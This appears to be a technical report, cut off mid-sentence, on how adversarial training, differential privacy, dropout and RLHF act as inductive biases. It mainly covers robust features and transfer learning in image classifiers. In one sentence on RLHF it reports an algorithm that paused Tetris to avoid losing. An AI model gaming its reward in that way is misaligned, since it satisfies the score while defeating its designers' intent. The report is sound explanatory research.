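# Safety techniques as inductive biases: what adversarial training, differential privacy, dropout and RLHF do beyond their original purpose

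## Inductive bias, safety techniques and how side effects are measured

Image classifiers hardened against attack are usually less accurate than ordinary ones at the task they learned. Yet the hardened classifiers often did better when Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reused both kinds for 12 other image tasks, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

Hardening of this sort is a safety technique, which here means any method that engineers adopt to protect against attacks, data leaks or unwanted behaviour. The better performance on other tasks was a side effect, meaning a change in what a model learns that was not the reason for adopting the technique. Side effects can be good or bad. They arise because a safety technique usually alters how a model trains, and training selects one of a very large number of solutions that fit the data. A learning method's inductive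 bias is whatever makes it favour some of those solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. A learner has to find a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It sees three cases: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8, and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that the rule leaves its input unchanged, f₁(x) = x, and would expect 0 to give 0. But there is also

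f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic that wraps round from 18 to 0. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits all three cases perfectly, and at 0 it gives 9.

The three cases don't determine the answer at 0. About 288 quintillion rules agree with them, and these divide evenly over the 19 possible answers. Being a straight line doesn't favour f₁ either. There are only 361 straight lines in this world, so one is unlikely to fit by luck, but the same is true of f₂'s family, the 361 cubic rules that begin x³ − 4x². That family looks contrived mostly to someone who already leans towards straight lines.

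A learner with no inductive bias cannot generalize. Suppose it gives every possible rule the same initial probability and discards those that the three cases contradict. The remaining rules are split evenly over the 19 possible answers for 0, so its prediction there is no better than picking one at random. Experience with earlier problems does not help either, as Ebtekar and colleagues show, because generalizing from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem and needs its own bias.

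Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with the example of someone who predicts, on three successive mornings, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Any method of prediction gets every morning right in one of the eight possible histories, makes one mistake in three of them, makes two mistakes in another three, and gets every morning wrong in the last. On average it does as well as a coin flip. This average treats all the histories as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald warn against the popular conclusion that all learning methods are equally good. The theorems do show that any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions must have some inductive bias. A safety technique therefore shifts a bias the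 model already had, and whether the shift helps depends on the data.

### What neural networks tend to pick up

Inductive bias often determines which features a model uses, where features are properties of an input that the model can detect and use for prediction. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position, and it used position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed. A convolutional network could not have relied on position in this way because it detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, so part of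 the bias came from the architecture.

Geirhos and colleagues name three other sources of inductive bias: the training data, the loss function (the score that training tries to minimize) and the optimization procedure. Safety techniques change these same parts of training, so they are likely to have side effects. Adversarial training puts worst-case versions of the inputs into the loss. The usual method for differential privacy adds noise to the optimization steps, and reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the training goal.

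Neural networks have a well-documented lean towards simple functions, and many explanations of their success on new data appeal to it, although *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that no proof yet connects the simplicity of an individual model to such success. Nor does the lean always help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, discuss a classifier that has to separate water birds from land birds, in photographs where the water birds mostly appear against water. A rule about the background is simpler than a rule about the bird. They treat learning as compression: a rule takes L bits to describe, and its imperfect predictions cost D extra bits for each training example, so that with N examples the total is

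L + N × D.

The bird rule has the larger L and the smaller D, so its total description length becomes the shorter of the two once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the rule took 1,000 more bits to describe and saved a tenth of a bit per photograph, its total would be shorter beyond 10,000 photographs. Networks that they trained on handwritten digits, with misleading colours and watermarks added, switched features in the order that this calculation predicts. With still more data, complicated cues that hold only in the training environments also start to shorten the total, and a preference for simplicity then protects against relying on them. So a technique that pushes a model towards simpler solutions could plausibly help at one dataset size and hurt at another.

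A representation is the pattern of internal activations by which a network encodes an input. Pretraining builds representations on a large, general dataset, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Transfer learning uses a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. Overfitting means doing well on the training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. Regularization is any constraint or noise that engineers add to training to reduce overfitting. Common forms are weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or cropped ones. *CHALLENGER* (2022), a paper on a training method for classifiers, also discusses adversarial training as a form of regularization. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data, as when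 stars and moons appear in corners where they didn't appear in training. A model that doesn't overfit may still fail on such data.

### What each method was first for

Adversarial training comes from computer security. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, often so slightly that a person would not notice. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of what adversarial robustness offers beyond security, explains that a typical network withstands a good deal of random noise, so random changes of the same size rarely cause errors. An attacker has to search for the particular directions in which the model is weak. Adversarial training runs that search during training and fits the model to the worst-case inputs it finds, to make the model robust, meaning that small changes to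 an input do not alter its prediction.

A trained model can leak details of the individual records it learned from. Differential privacy (DP) limits this by guaranteeing that adding or removing one training example barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. The usual way to get this guarantee for a neural network is to train it with DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights) that clips each example's gradient to limit that example's influence on a step, then adds noise.

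Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for goals that are hard to write down. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect a reward, and when programmers write that reward by hand, the system can often collect it without doing what they intended. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing, rather than learning to play it. RLHF trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. Newer kinds of alignment training for language models have broadly the same purpose but work differently.

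Dropout did not originate as a safety technique, and it is on the list only because of an analogy with fraud prevention. Its inventors designed it as a regularizer that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step, so that the units cannot come to rely on one another. Better performance on new data is therefore its intended effect, while a gain in safety would be a side effect.

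### How a side effect shows up

The obvious measurement is accuracy on held-out data, examples the model did not see during training. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average loss on the training examples and its expected loss on new ones, and it shows how far the model has overfitted. Neither number shows what the model has learned. In the stars and moons example, the position rule would have scored well on a test set with the same layout as the training set.

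Reusing frozen features tests the representation more directly. Salman and colleagues passed the images of each new dataset through a pretrained network, recorded the activations of the second-to-last layer, and trained a linear classifier on them. Because the network stays fixed, the score depends on how well a linear classifier can separate the new classes using the existing features. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks. Fine-tuning often gives better results, but it is a weaker test of the original representation because it can improve a poor one.

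The same test works for language. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a language model on one task, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. They did this to measure how much general-purpose information the fine-tuning had destroyed. Adding a constant to every activation would move the representations but leave the information intact, so measuring how far they had moved, though easier, would not have answered the question.

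Averages can also hide large changes in accuracy on rare groups. If a group makes up 2% of the data and the model's accuracy on it drops from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, which a small gain elsewhere could offset. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal the drop, as would reporting it for the long tail, the many rare or atypical examples that together make up a large part of real data. Separate reporting matters most for techniques such as DP-SGD, which limit by design how much the model can learn from any single example.

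For models that write text, researchers can also measure the diversity of outputs. They sample many answers to the same prompt and measure how much the answers differ in wording or substance. A model may answer correctly more often than before but lose most of this diversity.

Finally, researchers can inspect a network's internals. They can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's representation of it, which does not work with ordinary networks. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) reported that robust models do well on new tasks, and traced individual predictions back to the training images that had influenced them most. Such evidence can suggest why a score changed, but on its own it is correlational, because a safety technique changes many things inside a network at once, some of which may not affect the score.

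### The matched control

When a robust model does better on some measurement than an ordinary one, the cause may be something other than robustness. Adversarial training also acts as a regularizer, and regularizers change generalization even when they have nothing to do with attacks. To attribute the improvement to robustness, researchers have to compare adversarial training with an ordinary regularizer tuned equally carefully and given equal compute.

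Aghajanyan and colleagues came close to running this comparison. An existing method, SMART, searches around each input for the small change that most alters the model's output, and penalizes that alteration. They kept the penalty but replaced the search with random noise. Every method had the same tuning budget, although some of the scores for the adversarial methods came from earlier publications. The random version matched or beat the adversarial ones on a range of language tasks, and it also did better than SMART in the frozen-feature test. It used less compute too, with each training step equivalent to four forward passes through the network, against at least six for the adversarial methods. The benefit therefore seems to have come from discouraging abrupt changes in the output, and the adversarial search was unnecessary.

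Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that, for images, robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer, and that regularization is the better explanation. To see how a model could transfer well without being robust, suppose that all real images lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, and that attacks move images off this surface. A model could behave arbitrarily badly off the surface, and so have no robustness, without losing any accuracy on real images from the old task or the new one.

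Their positive argument is incomplete. In their simplest example, they limit the size of the function that a model may learn and prove that a tighter limit never widens the gap between its loss on the new task and its loss on the old one. But tightening the limit by some amount raises the old loss by exactly that amount, and can raise the new loss by no more than that. The gap can therefore shrink while the model gets worse at both tasks. The experiments are stronger evidence because they also measure performance on the new task directly, and they include cases where more robust models transferred worse.

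Unequal tuning can decide the result of a comparison. When tuning budgets differ, a comparison "measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new optimizers train language models up to twice as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Optimizers are not safety techniques, but comparing them raises the same problem. In a widely used setup, tuning a single setting of AdamW doubled its speed. Against a properly tuned AdamW, the new optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

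Adversarial training is particularly exposed to this problem because it has an extra setting, ε, the size of the perturbations that the model must withstand. For their classification tasks, Salman and colleagues chose ε with one set of random seeds and measured the result with another, which rules out picking a winner by luck. But the ordinary models had no comparable setting to tune. One of their object-detection experiments compared twelve robust networks, each with a different ε, with a single standard network. Most of the robust networks seem to have done better, so the result probably doesn't come only from picking the best of twelve, but it would have been fairer to train the standard network with, say, twelve strengths of weight decay.

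A tuned mixture of ordinary regularizers could be a strong baseline for safety techniques. On tabular data, *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets* (2021) compared networks that used one regularizer at a time with networks that used a mixture tuned to each dataset, and the mixture beat every single regularizer by a statistically significant margin. A safety technique that improves on weight decay alone may therefore still do worse than a tuned mixture.

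A fair comparison also has to match training compute. Fine-tuning a robust model takes the same compute as fine-tuning an ordinary one, but Utrera and colleagues note that the initial training takes considerably more. That extra compute could have gone into training an ordinary model for longer or making it larger. A team that needs robustness anyway can take the better transfer as a bonus, whatever caused it, but a team that only wants the transfer has to know whether a regularizer that needs less compute would have done the same.

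## Adversarial training as a way to learn reusable image features

Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups began to study adversarially trained networks for reasons other than security. Training against attacks had changed which image features the networks used. The new features made more sense to people and worked better on some new tasks. Most of this evidence comes from the convolutional image classifiers of those years, so the findings need to be checked on later models.

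### The objective and the algorithm

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small over pairs of an image x and its label y. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over the data and δ is the perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values. The size of δ may not exceed ε. Researchers usually measure this size by the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, or by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. When ε = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

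A typical input image has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation at an ℓ2 limit of 3, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by less than 0.01.

No formula gives the worst perturbation, so the algorithm has to search for it. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the version that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues used in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), each training step goes as follows:

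1. Take a batch of images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value.
3. Move the perturbation a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε = 3, shrink it back to that length. This is the projection.
5. Repeat the last three operations until the search has taken seven steps.
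6. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

Every step of the search needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. Salman and colleagues, whose transfer experiments are described at the start of this report, used three steps, which reduces the factor to about four.

The weight update treats the perturbed images as ordinary training data, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, a step that reduces the loss at the worst-case inputs also reduces the worst-case loss. A seven-step search finds the worst case only approximately, but in practice the worst-case loss falls steadily during training.

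### Why the objective favours some features

An artificial problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this objective selects features. A learner must predict a label y, either +1 or −1, from one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. A single weak feature barely helps, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time.

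The average of all the weak features predicts the label much better. It still has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary learner will rely on this average more than on the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

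Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with the natural spread of 1. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves its mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average of the weak features is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign and its 95% accuracy unchanged. A learner that trains on attacked examples therefore does best to keep the strong feature and ignore the 10,000 weak ones.

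No classifier can avoid this choice. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time. The strong feature contradicts the label in 5% of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features in the rest. An attacker can take a normal case, where all the evidence agrees, and reverse the weak features. The result looks like a case with the opposite label and a misleading strong feature, so the classifier usually follows the weak features and gets it wrong. Its accuracy under attack can't exceed 19%. This limit follows from the distribution of the data, so more training data would not change it.

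Tsipras and colleagues also prove that training makes this selection. When the weak features are a third stronger than in the example, a common type of linear classifier with ordinary training is more than 99% accurate normally but less than 1% accurate under attack. With adversarial training, it is 95% accurate in both conditions. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s behaved similarly. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. At least in this simple setting, robustness comes from which features the classifier uses, and adversarial training is one of several ways to choose them.

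### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the distinction precise. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means it correlates with the label y. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. In the example above, each weak feature has a usefulness of 0.03, which drops to −0.03 under attack, so it is useful but non-robust. The strong feature's usefulness drops only from 0.90 to 0.84.

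An ordinary loss function does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. If real images contain many useful non-robust features, standard networks will use them, and an attacker can exploit them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by constructing new training sets.

To build one of these sets, the researchers replaced each training image with an unrelated image, which they adjusted until it produced nearly the same activations in a robust network's second-to-last layer. The new images thus kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A fresh network trained on them in the ordinary way did well on normal test images and had considerable resistance to attacks. When the researchers repeated the procedure using a standard network instead of the robust one, the fresh network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

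For another training set, they changed each image imperceptibly so that a standard network would misclassify it, then used the wrong answer as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Networks trained on this data still classified normal test images well above chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, it was 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

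With random labels, a little visible information could have leaked through, so a harder version of the experiment assigned wrong labels by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, and a network that learned from them would have classified real dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animal classes, so the networks must have learned something real from patterns that people cannot see.

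This does not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in a particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. Features that are useful on one dataset also may not be useful on others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which non-robust features count as equal to natural ones only if a network can learn good representations from them alone.

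Utrera and colleagues base their argument for transfer on this gap. They suppose that many non-robust features are specific to the source dataset, so they raise accuracy there but help little elsewhere. A network that doesn't use them should then be less accurate on the source dataset but more accurate when transferred to others.

### Robustness as a prior

If adversarial training selects features, engineers could use it to choose an inductive bias. Engstrom and colleagues call this a prior on the features a network can learn, and compare it with convolutional layers, which build in invariance to position. People do not notice small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should tend to learn the features that people use.

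Ilyas and colleagues analyse the prior's effect in a simple mathematical model where each of two classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Adversarial training finds the correct centres of the clouds but overestimates their spread, most noticeably in directions where the real spread is small. This makes the classifier less sensitive to those directions, even when they are informative. As ε grows, the classifier relies more on the attacker's distance measure and less on the one implied by the data.

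Engstrom and colleagues compared a robust ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, with a standard one to see what robust networks had learned from real images. Their first test was inversion, in which they recorded the second-to-last layer's activations for a target photograph, then altered an unrelated picture by gradient descent until it gave nearly the same activations. With the robust network, the altered picture came to resemble the target, whereas with the standard network it still looked like the original picture. Inversion with the robust network worked even for photographs from classes outside the training data and for kaleidoscope patterns.

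The local stability that training imposes doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers limited how far the picture could change, the robust network's representation did not come close to the target's until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. They also blended the representations of two photographs and inverted the blend, which produced plausible intermediate images, whereas blending the pixels would produce two faint, overlapping pictures.

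Feature visualization searches for the input that most strongly activates a single unit. For the standard network, gradient ascent produced images that looked meaningless or barely different from the starting image. For the robust network, it produced recognizable patterns, and each unit gave the same kind of pattern from different starting images. These patterns also matched the test photographs that activated the unit most. Visualizations of standard networks usually need extra constraints that favour natural-looking images, which make it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network itself.

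The same procedure can edit images if it is stopped early. Engstrom and colleagues increased a chosen unit's activation until it exceeded every other unit's, which added stripes or red limbs to an animal while preserving the rest of the picture.

These comparisons rely mostly on people looking at example images, but the contrast is large and appears on both the nine-class and the full ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the loss gradients, which show the pixels that affect a prediction most. The gradients followed edges and other visible structure in robust networks but looked like noise in standard ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier penalized large input gradients directly, and on digits and characters that penalty alone made the gradients more meaningful to people. Adversarial search is therefore probably not the only way to get this effect.

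### How well the features transfer

Interpretable features are not necessarily useful. In 2020, Salman and colleagues tested usefulness directly with transfer experiments. They trained standard and robust versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider ResNet-50s on ImageNet, using nine ℓ2 limits from 0.01 to 5 for the robust versions. They then transferred each network to 12 datasets, either by training a linear classifier on its frozen features or by fine-tuning the whole network.

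The table gives the best standard network's accuracy on each dataset, in per cent, and how many percentage points higher or lower the best robust network scored.

| Dataset | Frozen, standard | Difference with robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Difference with robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 60.08 | +21.08 | 86.20 | +3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 81.29 | +14.21 | 97.72 | +0.98 |
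| Cars | 44.54 | +6.81 | 91.37 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | +5.72 | 86.19 | +0.07 |
| Food | 65.73 | +3.59 | 88.61 | +0.49 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | +2.78 | 63.90 | +1.07 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | +2.53 | 94.85 | +0.82 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40 | +2.35 | 75.90 | +0.51 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | +2.29 | 86.54 | +1.38 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | +0.22 | 97.13 | −0.19 |
| Pets | 91.92 | +0.16 | 94.43 | −0.07 |
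| Describable Textures | 70.32 | +0.06 | 76.11 | +0.94 |

With frozen features, the average gain is about five points, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of that, and without them the average is under three points. With fine-tuning, the average gain falls to about three quarters of a point, and there is no gain on Cars, Aircraft, Flowers and Pets. Fine-tuning also gives much higher accuracy on most of these datasets, so anyone who can fine-tune has little to gain from starting with a robust model.

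Some of the frozen-feature gains may have little to do with robustness. On Food and SUN397, the three narrower architectures gained less than half a point at any ε. The gains in the table come from the widest network and already appear at ε = 0.01, a perturbation equivalent to changing six of the 150,528 values by the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. On CIFAR-100, the widest network's accuracy rose from 57.68% to 72.88% between ε = 0 and ε = 0.01, while none of the narrower networks gained more than about two points. The standard version of the widest network may simply have been a weak baseline. That would also weaken the finding that standard networks stop improving at transfer as they get wider while robust ones continue to improve.

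The CIFAR results are much more convincing, since accuracy rose with ε in all four architectures, up to an ε of about 3. Over that range, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with frozen ResNet-50 features rose from 79.61% to 94.77%. But the same increase in ε lowered accuracy from 48.35% to 37.10% on Birdsnap and from 90.92% to 82.54% on Pets.

Image resolution seems to explain much of the difference, since robust features help most clearly on coarse or blurry images. CIFAR images have only 32 × 32 pixels, so Salman and colleagues had to enlarge them about sevenfold to fit the networks. When they shrank the other ten datasets to the same size and enlarged them again, robust features helped there too. As robustness increased, a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 56.55% to 78.86% on Caltech-101 and from 53.98% to 70.16% on Pets. At full resolution, the same increases in ε had lowered accuracy on both datasets.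 The team suggests that a robust network cannot detect distinctions smaller than its ε, which matters for telling dog breeds apart but not for telling a ship from a frog. Standard networks may also depend on fine detail and do badly on images that lack it.

Utrera and colleagues trained four ResNet-50s on ImageNet: one normally and three adversarially, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3, an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255 or an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. They then fine-tuned these networks on six datasets, using ten different amounts of training data and updating either the final layer alone or the final layer plus one, three or nine blocks of layers. With repeats, this came to 14,400 fine-tuned models. The network trained with the ℓ2 limit transferred best, and fine-tuning one or three blocks worked better than zero or nine.

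In the best configuration, the robust network beat the standard one on all six datasets, and its lead was larger when there were few training images. A small advantage on a full dataset can therefore understate the benefit for someone with only a few labelled images. With 3,200 images, the robust network was ahead on all six datasets after 11 passes through the data. The advantage was largest on the two datasets that look least like ImageNet: SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters.

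Some results from this period conflict. Utrera and colleagues found that CIFAR needed a smaller ε than their other datasets, whereas Salman and colleagues found that it needed a larger one, probably because the first group compared CIFAR with digits and characters and the second compared it with detailed photographs. A conflict with an earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues is harder to explain. In that study, an ImageNet network trained with an ℓ∞ limit transferred to CIFAR less accurately than a standard one. Utrera and colleagues point to the type of limit as the reason, but Salman and colleagues found that networks trained with ℓ∞ limits did better than standard ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Other details of training probably matter as well.

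### Testing the explanations

Robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture than standard networks do, but this proposed explanation for their better transfer can be at most part of the answer. Utrera and colleagues tested both kinds of network on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the shapes in ImageNet pictures but alters their textures. The robust network scored 20.1% and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such images, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%. If reduced dependence on texture explained the better transfer, networks trained on Stylized ImageNet should also transfer well. Salman and colleagues found that these networks transferred worse than adversarially robust ones on every dataset compared.

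*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) links better transfer to representations that retain less information about the image. The results by dataset fit this explanation better than the idea that robust representations retain more. Between ε = 0 and ε = 3, ResNet-50 lost about 13 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 11 on Birdsnap while gaining 15 on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if training had discarded fine detail and kept coarse structure. The inversion results seem to show robust representations retaining more of the image, but a reconstruction can look right to a person without that fine detail.

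Lower accuracy on the source task is still a disadvantage for transfer. Salman and colleagues trained six other architectures at a fixed ε of 3 and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better to CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.97). Robustness and source accuracy both seem to help transfer, but increasing ε raises robustness and lowers source accuracy. This would explain why the best ε depends on the dataset.

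The most ambitious explanation was closeness to human perception, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still treated as an unconfirmed hypothesis in 2020. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tested how closely networks' perception resembles human perception in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They considered all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They sampled from this set by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the network's confidence passed the threshold. They then estimated the number of dimensions along which the samples varied.

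CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. The images that a standard network confidently classified as "cat", or as any other class, varied along about 3,060 of them, while real photographs of a class varied along only about 10. Salvatore and colleagues describe this mismatch as exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The mismatch would also explain why attacks succeed. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies close to it.

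Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250, and most of their samples looked like noise. Only these networks produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images produced nothing recognizable.

This is consistent with the earlier visualizations, because a robust network can respond most strongly to dog-like patterns and still classify a great deal of noise as a dog. Engstrom and colleagues pushed a unit's activation as high as they could, while Salvatore and colleagues stopped at the first image that passed the threshold. The estimated gap is probably too large, because it uses photographs to represent human perception, and people also recognize sketches and noisy pictures. Even so, robust networks still seem to differ a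 lot from human perception, though less than standard networks do.

Another result in the same paper is a more direct problem for this explanation. CLIP, which learned to match images with text from a very large dataset, generalizes well to new tasks. Yet the images it matches strongly with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" vary along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and samples of them look like noise to people. Features can evidently be widely reusable without resembling human perception in this way.

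Adversarial training may help because it regularizes, as Xu and colleagues argue. The resolution results suggest training on blurred images as a simple control. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Despite the title, the training images had ordinary blur or noise rather than worst-case perturbations. Fine-tuning on blurred images improved accuracy on new blurred images, with little or no change on clean ones. The experiment did not test transfer to datasets such as CIFAR, but it shows that a network can learn to handle missing detail without adversarial search.

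### Robust features and newer models

In 2020, Salman et al. and Utrera et al. compared robust networks with standard classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Many later vision models are self-supervised: they learn from images without labels, for example by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. The advantage that robust networks had over standard classifiers may not hold against these newer models.

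Self-supervised models already have some of the relevant properties. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that several, including SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, cope better with image corruptions such as blur and noise. DINO is no more resistant to deliberate attacks than models trained with ordinary supervision. A model can therefore tolerate corruption without resisting attacks, and tolerance to corruption may be what matters for blurry target images.

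Some newer results also show high accuracy without robustness. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), a standard vision transformer reached 97.88% accuracy on clean images but fell to nearly zero under most attacks. Classifiers built on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, scored between 71% and 82% on clean images, and one of them still scored 56% under a strong set of attacks. The models differ in more than robustness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of robustness on clean accuracy, but it gives no reason to choose robust features for clean accuracy alone.

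Recent theory makes a stronger case for transferring robustness itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input, without weight updates. After adversarial pretraining, a sufficiently deep model can approach the best possible accuracy under attack on every task in a certain family, even when the examples are clean and the task is new. Standard pretraining cannot achieve this with any amount of data. However, adversarial pretraining can lower accuracy on clean inputs, even with unlimited data, so the benefit that transfers is robustness, which the technique was designed to provide.

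It is not yet clear whether robust features still give better clean accuracy than the best self-supervised ones. A fair test would pretrain both on the same data. Models such as CLIP learned from far more images than the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet, and that difference alone could outweigh a gain of a few points from robustness.

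## When adversarial training raises ordinary accuracy and when it lowers it

Making an image classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy on unmodified images (clean accuracy). Yet three methods from 2015 to 2019 use adversarial perturbations to raise clean accuracy above that of ordinary training. They still search for harmful perturbations but change other parts of the training, which helps explain why clean accuracy usually drops.

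### The usual loss

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of ordinary accuracy for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same strong set of attacks, AutoAttack. The table gives averages in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The same-architecture column covers only models for which Bunzel found a published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

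| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean gap, same architecture | Clean gap, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 | −17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −13.96 | −29.47 |

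The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and sometimes more data. CoCa, the best ordinary model on ImageNet, was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. The same-architecture column may understate the loss on ImageNet, because many of the ordinary accuracies there come from an older training recipe.

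The gap in clean accuracy between newly published robust models and the best ordinary model has narrowed. On ImageNet, it fell from about 25 points in 2019 to under 14 in 2024, as the robust models' average clean accuracy rose from 62.56% to 77.35%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from about 12 points to 8. Bunzel's collection has no models newer than 2024, but *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

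Tsipras and colleagues' example, where a robust learner has to give up many weak but useful features, implies that some loss is unavoidable. Engineers can choose how much to accept. A common method called TRADES, which *SORA* (2026) describes, minimizes

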